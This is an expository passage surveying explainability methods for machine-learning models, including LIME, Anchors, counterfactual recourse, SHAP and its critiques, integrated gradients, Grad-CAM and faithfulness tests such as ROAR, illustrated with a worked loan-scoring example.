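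Researchers also run LIME with very different settings. Ribeiro and colleagues took 15,000 samples per explanation in their tests on reviews, whereas *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200, with a width of 0.1. Gaudel et al. got only zeros at that width, although it may behave differently on other data with another implementation. Two papers that report results "for LIME" may therefore have tested rather different methods.

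The time it takes to explain a decision depends mostly on how quickly the black-box model returns predictions. In 2016, a laptop ran 5,000 queries on a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds, while explaining one output of an image network took about 10 minutes.

### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

Two years later, in *Anchors*, the same team (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) criticised LIME for leaving readers to guess where an explanation stops applying. Their example is a model that judges whether a review is favourable. LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this weight to a sentence containing "not good" will expect the wrong answer.

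An *anchor* is a rule that is nearly enough on its own to fix the output. The *rule* is a set of conditions that the input meets, such as "contains both 'not' and 'bad'". Its *precision* is the share of altered inputs meeting those conditions that get the same output as the original. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that meet the conditions. The method looks for the rule R that solves

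maximise cov(R), subject to P(prec(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

so it wants the widest coverage among rules whose precision very probably reaches the threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The probability comes in because the method only estimates precision from samples, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong.

For A, assume that the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The search starts from an empty rule, which has a precision of 75% because the lender refuses six of the eight kinds. Adding "clean record" leaves the precision at 75%, adding "steady income" lowers it to 50%, and adding "high debt" raises it to 100%. The anchor is therefore "if debt is high, refuse", with 50% coverage. This rule is a sufficient reason in the terms of Barceló and colleagues. Anchors in general relax that idea by allowing a few exceptions.

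With more features, trying every combination would take too long. The algorithm adds one condition at a time and concentrates its queries on the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart, until one is clearly better or the difference is too small to matter. Each explanation may still take many queries. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the process by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to 400 decision trees that together predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough by itself for the model to predict "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Cases close to a decision boundary may need longer rules that cover fewer people. For one restaurant review, *A Sea of Words* (2022) shows a four-word anchor with a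 precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. Nearly nine in ten of the altered reviews fell outside the rule, which gives a reader no guidance about them.

Precision also depends on which altered inputs the method generates. Suppose that half of all applicants had a steady income and, independently of that, one in ten had low debt. The lender would then refuse 95% of applicants. A rule with no conditions would reach the 0.95 threshold with 100% coverage, so the explanation for A's refusal would cite nothing about A.

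### Counterfactual explanations

Neither LIME's points nor an anchor directly shows A what to do. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose giving people counterfactual explanations instead. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They argue that such an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without the lender having to disclose how the model works.

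To find one, they keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual input and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the person's real circumstances. The search raises λ step by step until x′ gets close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues used the model's gradients to speed this up, which requires some access to its internals, but other methods search with queries alone.

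For the lender's three yes-or-no facts, the search soon finds the answers given earlier. Low debt alone raises A to 90, while B has to change both income and debt.

With numerical inputs, the result depends on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest answer changed the student's race to −0.3, a meaningless value. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to 5.3, on a scale that normally ends around 4.

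The trouble was that this distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large steps, although exam scores vary far more. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies. This distance also tends to produce answers that change only a few features. For the same student it left the grades alone and gave an exam score of 33.5 and white race. No student can act on the second part, but it reveals that the prediction depended on race. The reverse inference fails. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

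There may be several equally good answers. An applicant with all three advantages would lose the loan after a single change, either losing the steady income or taking on debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied set of answers, since the smallest change to the input may be the hardest to make in practice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls the nearest input with a different output a "strong" counterfactual, and any input with a different output a "weak" one. Practical search methods do not guarantee finding a strong one. Günther and colleagues also doubt that either kind reveals much about a model of unlimited complexity.

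### From explanation to advice

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable decision. It requires more than a counterfactual, which may change facts the person can't control, such as age, or change one fact while ignoring its links to others. For example, if A cleared the debt with a payout for leaving a steady job, the score would fall from 50 to 30.

Wachter and colleagues left such links out on purpose, because accurate causal models are hard to build and a person checking for errors does not need one. If the lender had recorded someone else's debt under A's name, A would only need to know that the debt affected the decision. The omission is harder to defend when a lender presents the counterfactual as a plan for A to follow.

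*RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 recourse methods on the same data and models. The table shows the results for five of these methods on a neural network that predicted credit default. The success rate is the share of people for whom the method found a change that reversed the decision. Each time is a total for up to 50 people.

| Method | What it aims for | Success rate | Average number of inputs changed (of 20) | Time |
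|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | the nearest input | 70% | 7.9 | 38 s |
| CoGS | few changes | 98% | 1.3 | 1.5 s |
| DiCE | several different answers | 100% | 7.8 | 349 s |
| PROBE | a limited risk of failure | 50% | 9.0 | 764 s |
| ROAR | advice that survives changes in the model | 100% | 20.0 | 61 s |

An applicant who is told that all 20 inputs should change learns very little. ROAR's answers were also nearly ten times as far from the applicants' real circumstances as the Wachter method's. Success depended on the type of model too. On a linear model of the same data, the Wachter method succeeded every time and took less than a second. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings, so tuning might change how the methods rank.

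Some methods search a local surrogate instead of the black box, so their advice can be wrong where the surrogate doesn't match the black box. The surrogate fitted around B predicts that a steady income alone would raise B's score to 56.4, enough for approval. B could find a steady job because of this prediction and still get a score of only 50 from the black box.

### Why good advice can stop working

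Lenders may retrain their models while an applicant is still working to get a better job or pay off a debt. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed with such changes in mind. They computed recommendations with a model trained on one set of German credit data, then checked them against a model trained on a related set that represented future data. With neural networks, the share of recommendations that still worked ranged from 34% for PROBE to 100% for LARR. LARR did not score 100% on other tasks, and it found no valid recommendation for anyone on a neural network that predicted reoffending.

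*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys ways to keep advice valid for longer. Some methods look for changes that would work with high probability if the model were retrained by the same procedure with different random choices. Others look for changes that work for every model whose weights are within a given range of the current ones. Such methods also seem to help when the lender's information is incomplete. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that with one fact missing, recommendations from robust methods worked in a median of 85.6% of cases, compared with 71.3% for other methods. The robust methods with the highest success rates also tended to require more of the person.

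The advice can itself change the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that screens applicants for programming jobs with a model that has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree is a cause of skill, while GitHub activity is mostly an effect of skill and can be faked with software. If many rejected applicants follow the company's advice to be more active on GitHub, activity stops indicating skill, so the next model no longer relies on it and rejects them again.

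König and colleagues simulated this with data on college admissions. They retrained the model on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice. For ordinary counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. It fell just as far for *causal recourse*, which accounts for links between facts but still aims only at a favourable output. It did not fall for *improvement-focused recourse*, which recommends the easiest action likely to make the person actually qualified. They had made effects easier to change than causes to bring out the contrast, so the 80% figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of how often advice fails.

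Advice to change a cause can fail too. In another of their examples, the company accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, who tend to be less self-reliant. If these people all get a degree as advised, only 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, fewer than half of the people with degrees are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

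König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only actions that improve a person's real qualification. To do this, a lender would have to know what makes people repay their loans, and a model that predicts repayment well does not supply that knowledge.

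## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: Shapley values and gradients

Applicants can learn from a counterfactual what to change, but some also want to know how much each fact counted. An applicant with all three advantages gets 70 points on top of the lender's basic 20, and 40 of the 70 come from steady income and low debt together, so dividing them requires a rule. The best-known rule comes from game theory, and a tool called SHAP has made it very common in machine learning. Someone who can see inside the model can instead use gradients to divide the output with less computation.

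### Sharing what a group earns

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how players who earn something together could divide it. His games have n players and a function v that gives the amount each group, or *coalition*, could earn on its own. An empty coalition earns nothing. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the extra amount the coalition earns when that player joins.

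This amount depends on which players have already joined. If the three facts are the players, low debt adds nothing to an empty coalition and 40 points to one that already includes steady income. Shapley's solution is to average each player's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Low debt joins after steady income in half of them, so it gets 20. Steady income gets the 20 it adds on its own plus half of the 40, and the record gets 10, for a total of 70.

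As a formula, the share of player i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where N is the set of all players, S is a coalition without player i, and |S| is its size. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

*TopoSHAP* (2026) attributes the popularity of this rule in XAI to four axioms that no other rule satisfies together:

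- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two games are combined into one, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why only one rule meets all the conditions. Any game is a combination of simple games, in each of which a certain group of players earns a fixed amount if all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and get nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the amount equally. By linearity, a player's share of the whole game is the sum of their shares in the simple games. The lender's formula already has this form, with 20 points for income, 10 for the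 record and 40 for income and low debt together. Splitting the 40 equally gives the same shares as before, without averaging over orders.

These axioms make sense for dividing money, but it is less clear that the resulting shares measure how important an input is. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) calls that interpretation ambiguous and points to the many other rules in game theory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, object to linearity in particular. Describing a game with 20 players takes 1,048,575 numbers, and the Shapley value reduces them to 20, so many different games get identical shares. They argue that this makes the rankings unreliable for identifying the players who help, and they propose nonlinear rules that keep the other axioms.

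### The SHAP values of applicant A

A model cannot run on a coalition of facts, because it needs a value for every input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fills the gap with averages, as some earlier methods had done. For a person with inputs x, it defines

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

For a set S of facts about a person, v(S) is the model's average output when those facts have the person's values and the others vary as they do in a population. Putting v into Shapley's formula gives the SHAP values. When S is empty, v(S) is the average output for the whole population. The SHAP values therefore add up to the difference between the person's output and that average.

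Suppose each of the lender's three facts is true for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The average score is then 45, and A's score is 50. The table lists every order in which A's facts (steady income, high debt, clean record) can be revealed.

| Order | Average score as the facts become known | Income | Debt | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, record | 45 → 65 → 45 → 50 | +20 | −20 | +5 |
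| income, record, debt | 45 → 65 → 70 → 50 | +20 | −20 | +5 |
| debt, income, record | 45 → 35 → 45 → 50 | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| debt, record, income | 45 → 35 → 40 → 50 | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| record, income, debt | 45 → 50 → 70 → 50 | +20 | −20 | +5 |
| record, debt, income | 45 → 50 → 40 → 50 | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | | **+15** | **−15** | **+5** |

The three values sum to 5 points, the difference between 45 and 50. The record's value is the easiest to calculate. When a formula simply adds an input's points, the SHAP value is those points times the difference between the input and its average, here 10 × (1 − ½) = 5.

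SHAP gives A's debt −15, yet clearing the debt would raise A's score by 40, from 50 to 90. Both numbers are correct. The 40 compares high debt with low debt for someone with a steady income. SHAP compares high debt with unknown debt, which is low half the time, so the loss is only 20 when the steady income is already known. When it isn't known, only half of the applicants in the average have a steady income, so the loss is 10. The average of 20 and 10 is 15. If A read the −15 as the full effect of the debt, A would expect a score of only 65 after paying it off.

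The answer also depends on whom A is compared with. An analyst can take the missing facts from a single reference applicant instead of the whole population.

| A compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone with none of the three advantages | 20 | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| the average applicant | 45 | +15 | −15 | +5 |
| someone with all three advantages | 90 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

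All three rows are Shapley values and satisfy the axioms. A lender could truthfully tell A that debt lowered A's score by 0, 15 or 40 points, so the SHAP values mean little to A unless the lender also names the comparison. The last row is probably the most useful to A, who wants to know why the lender refused.

### When the inputs are related

So far the three facts have been independent. When they aren't, there are two ways to average over the unknown ones. *Independent averaging* draws the unknown facts from the whole population, regardless of the known facts. *Conditional averaging* draws them only from people who share the known facts.

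Suppose the lender also records home ownership, which the formula ignores, and the homeowners happen to be exactly the applicants with clean records, including A. Independent averaging gives the record +5 and home ownership 0. With conditional averaging, learning that A owns a home reveals the clean record, so whichever of the two inputs comes first raises the average by 5 and the other adds nothing. Each therefore gets +2.5. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only independent averaging guarantees a value of 0 for an input the model ignores.

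Independent averaging has a different drawback. It runs the model on homeowners with bad records, who don't exist. This does no harm with the lender's formula, but a trained model can give strange outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and those outputs enter the averages. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which problem is worse. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent averaging almost everywhere, because conditional averaging confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional averaging for risk management, because impossible combinations can lead to implausibly large values for closely related inputs.

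The choice between independent and conditional averaging should depend on the question. Independent averaging suits an engineer looking for a fault, who wants to know which inputs the model uses. An auditor may care more about what can be inferred from the inputs. If a model ignored ethnicity but used postcodes, conditional averaging could give ethnicity a share of the score, since ethnicity helps to predict the postcode. Independent averaging would give ethnicity 0, and a lender could present that as proof of fairness.

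### Computing the values

Each additional input doubles the number of coalitions, and each coalition needs its own average over the population. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 inputs. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, so a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely.

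The simplest approximation is to draw some orders at random, which amounts to filling in a few rows of a table like A's. Drawing four times as many orders halves the typical error.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, works much like LIME. It fits a points system

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i · z_i

where z_i is 1 if fact i is known and 0 if it isn't. The difference from LIME lies in the weights. KernelSHAP weights a coalition with |z| of the n facts by

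(n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|)]

where C(n, |z|) is the number of coalitions of that size. It also forces g to match the average output when no facts are known and the actual output when all of them are. With ten facts, a coalition of one or of nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full show most clearly what a single fact does. For A's three facts the weights are all equal, and the best fit is again +15, −15 and +5. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. In practice KernelSHAP samples far fewer, so its results are estimates, and by default it averages independently.

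TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only for decision trees and sets of trees. A tree's output depends on which leaf a case reaches, and the path to a leaf tests only a few inputs. For that leaf, all the other inputs are null players. TreeSHAP groups the coalitions of the remaining inputs by size instead of listing them, and linearity lets it add the results over leaves and trees. The number of steps grows in proportion to T·L·D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this comes to about 2.3 million steps, even if the data have 100 columns. However, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values give little information about how a decision tree behaves on other inputs unless its depth is limited.

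### When the deciding input gets a score of zero

The sharpest criticism of SHAP applies even when its values are computed exactly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, call an input *relevant* to an output if it belongs to some sufficient reason with no unnecessary facts. In A's refusal, high debt alone is sufficient, so debt is relevant and the other two facts are not. The paper shows that SHAP can give a relevant input a value of zero while giving irrelevant inputs nonzero values.

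In their example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. One student is on the honours programme, comes from a city and studies sciences. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, so her home and subject make no difference to her prediction. It predicts none for students outside the programme, except those in the arts. The table gives her SHAP values for two versions of the model, which differ only in their predictions for these arts students.

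| Fact about the student | Other arts students: 4 (rural) or 7 (urban) activities | Other arts students: 2 (rural) or 3 (urban) activities |
|---|---|---|
| Honours programme | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban household | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The only fact that determines her prediction gets a value of 0 in the first version and the largest value in the second, although nothing has changed for her or any other honours student.

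Her honours status gets a value of 0 because its gains and losses cancel exactly over all the orders. If it becomes known first, it lowers the average prediction from 1.42 to 1. If it becomes known last, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1. An input with a value of 0 can therefore still affect the prediction. The null player axiom guarantees only that an input without any effect gets 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked every function with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. None had the complete reversal, in which every relevant input gets 0 and every irrelevant one gets a non-zero value, but the most common of the seven other problems on their list occurred in over 99% of the functions. Their earlier paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.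 *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous function of two real-valued inputs that has the same fault, so the fault does not depend on treating classes as numbers or on sudden jumps in the output.

How serious this is depends on what the reader wants to know. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, A's SHAP values for the decision are +0.125 for income, −0.375 for debt and 0 for the record. Income is irrelevant to the refusal, but its positive value still shows that a steady income makes approval more likely, on average, than an unknown one. The value is misleading only if someone reads it as a reason for the refusal. The 0 in the student's case is harder to defend, because anyone who takes it to mean "unimportant" will overlook the one fact that determined her prediction.

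Sarpong and Commey are less troubled by such conflicts, saying that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Others defend SHAP by its record, and Létoffé and colleagues quote one such defence, based on more than 34,000 citations by May 2025 and discoveries in science, engineering and business. They reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. A discovery confirmed by independent experiment no longer depends on SHAP, so the reassessment matters most where the ranking of inputs is itself the finding. A common example is dropping inputs whose SHAP values are small on average across the data, a practice that *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) examines.

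### Attempts to repair SHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute the problem to the averages rather than to Shapley's rule, and they replace only the averages. In their version, nuSHAP, a coalition of facts is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. For A's refusal, every coalition that includes high debt is worth 1, so debt gets 1 and the other facts get 0. The honours student's status also gets 1. With exact calculation, an input gets 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

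When the output is a number, the repair also requires choosing how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If A's score must be exactly 50, all three facts are necessary, and each gets ⅓. If any score within 10 points of 50 counts, income and debt get ½ each and the record gets 0. If any score within 30 points counts, debt gets 1 and the other two get 0.

NuSHAP is also hard to compute exactly, and Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it. Their tool estimates the values from random orders of the facts. For complex models, even checking whether a coalition guarantees the output can take too long, so the tool checks only within a sample of cases. It can therefore miss exceptions outside the sample, as an anchor can.

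Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with nuSHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few inputs. Average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small set of iris flowers with four measurements each, which is more varied than their summary of "essentially no correlation" suggests. Low overlap is unsurprising for the digits, where each method picks a handful of pixels out of 784. The two methods also measure different things, so their disagreement alone can't show which ranking would serve a user better.

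The all-or-nothing version gives no credit to a coalition that rules out most, but not all, of the ways to change the output. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) instead count how many output-changing inputs each coalition rules out, considering only those that change no more facts than necessary. In one of their examples, any two of three facts guarantee the output, so nuSHAP gives each fact ⅓. Seven inputs could change the output: one by altering facts 1 and 2, four by altering facts 1 and 3, and two by altering facts 2 and 3. Splitting the credit for each input equally between the two facts it alters gives fact 3 credit for 3 of the seven, fact 1 for 2.5 and fact 2 for 1.5. For decision trees, a computer can find these scores in polynomial time.

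### Gradients

SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs. People who have a neural network's weights can also use its *gradient*, a list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training, gives the slopes for all the inputs at once. This makes gradients attractive for images, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers.

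If the lender's formula accepts values between 0 and 1, its slopes at A's position are 20 for income, 40 for debt and 10 for the record. The slope for debt equals the gain from clearing the debt, a gain that SHAP's −15 did not show. They match exactly because each slope in this formula stays constant as its own input changes. For most models, a slope describes only the effect of a very small change in an input.

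A slope can also miss an input that mattered a lot. Suppose another lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income, up to £40,000. For someone who earns £60,000, the slope is 0 because a small change in income would not change the score. Yet income contributed 40 points. Researchers call this *saturation*.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids the problem by adding up slopes along a straight line from a *baseline* input x′ to the actual input x:

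IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of no income, the slope is 1 for the first two-thirds of the path to £60,000 and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is ⅔. Multiplying ⅔ by 60 gives the 40 points. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), because slope times distance, summed along a path, gives the total change. Software typically approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

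For the original lender's applicant with all three advantages, integrated gradients with a baseline of no advantages gives 40, 20 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. But if a model computes x1·x2² and both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients assigns ⅓ to x1 and ⅔ to x2, whereas the Shapley value of each is ½. The results differ because the Shapley value compares only "present" with "absent", while integrated gradients also depends on how the output grows in between.

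The baseline has the same role as the reference applicant in SHAP, and a poor choice can hide inputs that the model uses. Many programs use a black image. The factor x_i − x′_i is then 0 for every black pixel, so a model that recognises crows by their black feathers would seem to ignore the feathers. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the picture or an average over many baselines from the training data. The path matters too, since the straight line passes through half-faded pictures unlike anything the model has seen. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called Guided Integrated Gradients, which takes a different path to avoid stretches with small slopes. Its attributions still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but it can treat two interchangeable inputs unequally.

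### Heatmaps of what an image model looked at

Maps of single pixels are often too speckled to read. *Class activation heatmaps* show broader regions. They work on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image. The last filtering layer produces a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The original method required a particular network design. Grad-CAM, its best-known successor, uses gradients to work with other designs too:

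heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

A_k(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j). The weight α_k is the slope of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. Software then stretches the resulting heatmap over the picture. In the husky and wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained, a map that responded to snow would probably have a large weight for "wolf", and the heatmap would highlight the snow.

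This kind of heatmap is much coarser than the picture. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The colours show only where a pattern was, so if a bright patch contains both a muzzle and some snow, the reader can't tell which one the model used. The formula also removes evidence against the class by replacing negative values with 0, and the colours do not add up to the model's score.

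Averaging the slopes can hide regions that the network used. Suppose a pattern counts for a class on the left of the picture and against it on the right, with slopes of +1 and −1. The average is 0, so the pattern disappears from the heatmap even though it affects the score on both sides. A variant called HiResCAM prevents this by multiplying each position by its own slope before adding up the maps, but the resulting heatmap is less smooth. How smooth or sharp a heatmap looks is not evidence that it is faithful to the network. Guided backpropagation, an older method known for crisp outlines, produces similar images even after someone has replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

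## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Anyone can check an explanation of applicant A's score, because the lender's formula fits on one line. For a real black box, there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew which inputs mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They predict what should happen if an explanation is faithful, such as a fall in the output when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and check whether it happens.

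### Deleting the inputs that rank highest

The tests that need the least computation involve deleting inputs and measuring how the output changes. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the output after deleting the top-ranked inputs, and it should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those inputs remain, and it should be small. *Infidelity* is the error in using the attributions to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input.

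*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these three measures disagree with one another. The lender's formula shows how this can happen. The applicant with all three advantages scores 90. In this example, an explanation may name only one fact, and deleting a fact means setting it to 0.

| Fact named | Drop after deleting it (should be large) | Drop after deleting the other two (should be small) |
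|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 60 | 50 |
| Low debt | 40 | 70 |
| Clean record | 10 | 60 |

Steady income ranks first on both measures. Low debt ranks above the clean record on comprehensiveness but below it on sufficiency, because low debt adds nothing to the model's output without steady income.

Some tests are too easy for certain methods. One test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to meet this condition pass automatically. A's SHAP values of +15, −15 and +5 pass, but +500, −500 and +5 would also pass because they have the same sum.

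A more serious problem is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything the model has seen. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the original photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the first network must have failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on. A large drop in accuracy after deletion may therefore be little evidence that the deleted pixels mattered.

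### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network and produce a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the heatmaps.

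For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network. The whole experiment used 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, at every level of deletion and on all three collections of photographs. Averaging the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, a popular technique called SmoothGrad, didn't help. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad measures how much they vary between copies.

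However, the retrained network is a different model from the one the heatmaps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test can therefore miss an input if another input holds the same information. Suppose again that the lender's homeowners are exactly the applicants with clean records. If an analyst deletes the record and retrains, the new model can get the same scores from home ownership, so the record will look unimportant even though the lender's formula uses it.

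The opposite error can also occur, as in an experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran on artificial data. Only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information about the answer, and they deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining but held up with it, which they took as evidence for retraining. But all 16 inputs shared a common source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel it out, so the original model had a real use for them. ROAR measures which inputs carry information about the answer, which is not quite the same as which inputs a given model uses.

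More recent work has found that the shape of the deleted area also affects the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; new version presented in 2026) compares two ways of deleting half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, neither of which uses information from the network. Retrained networks classified 71% of the pictures correctly when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle was deleted. The pixels around a small gap show roughly what was in it, whereas a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

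Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps, which makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it cannot add information about it. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. The effect was largest on the bird photographs. The results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of the advantage of these two methods may come only from the shape of the deleted areas.

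Another approach is to train the model in advance on inputs with parts deleted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of input changes to within a stated error, and if the model was trained on such changes. If the changes hide words, for example, the model must have been trained on texts with hidden words. This removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but only for models whose developers planned for it.

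Researchers with access to a language model's internals can also test an explanation by changing those internals directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that a second network had picked out. It compared SHAP's ranking of the features with the effects of artificially strengthening or weakening them. The ranking correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 in one version of the test and 0.28 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. In neither version did SHAP reliably predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Its correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05 in one version, where the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41.

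### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the images' content, such a network has to memorise its training images, and its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

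Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, producing heatmaps that looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such output can seem to explain how a network recognised a bird, because readers expect to see the bird's outline.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the heatmap regardless of the slopes. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could mistake the heatmap of a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation.

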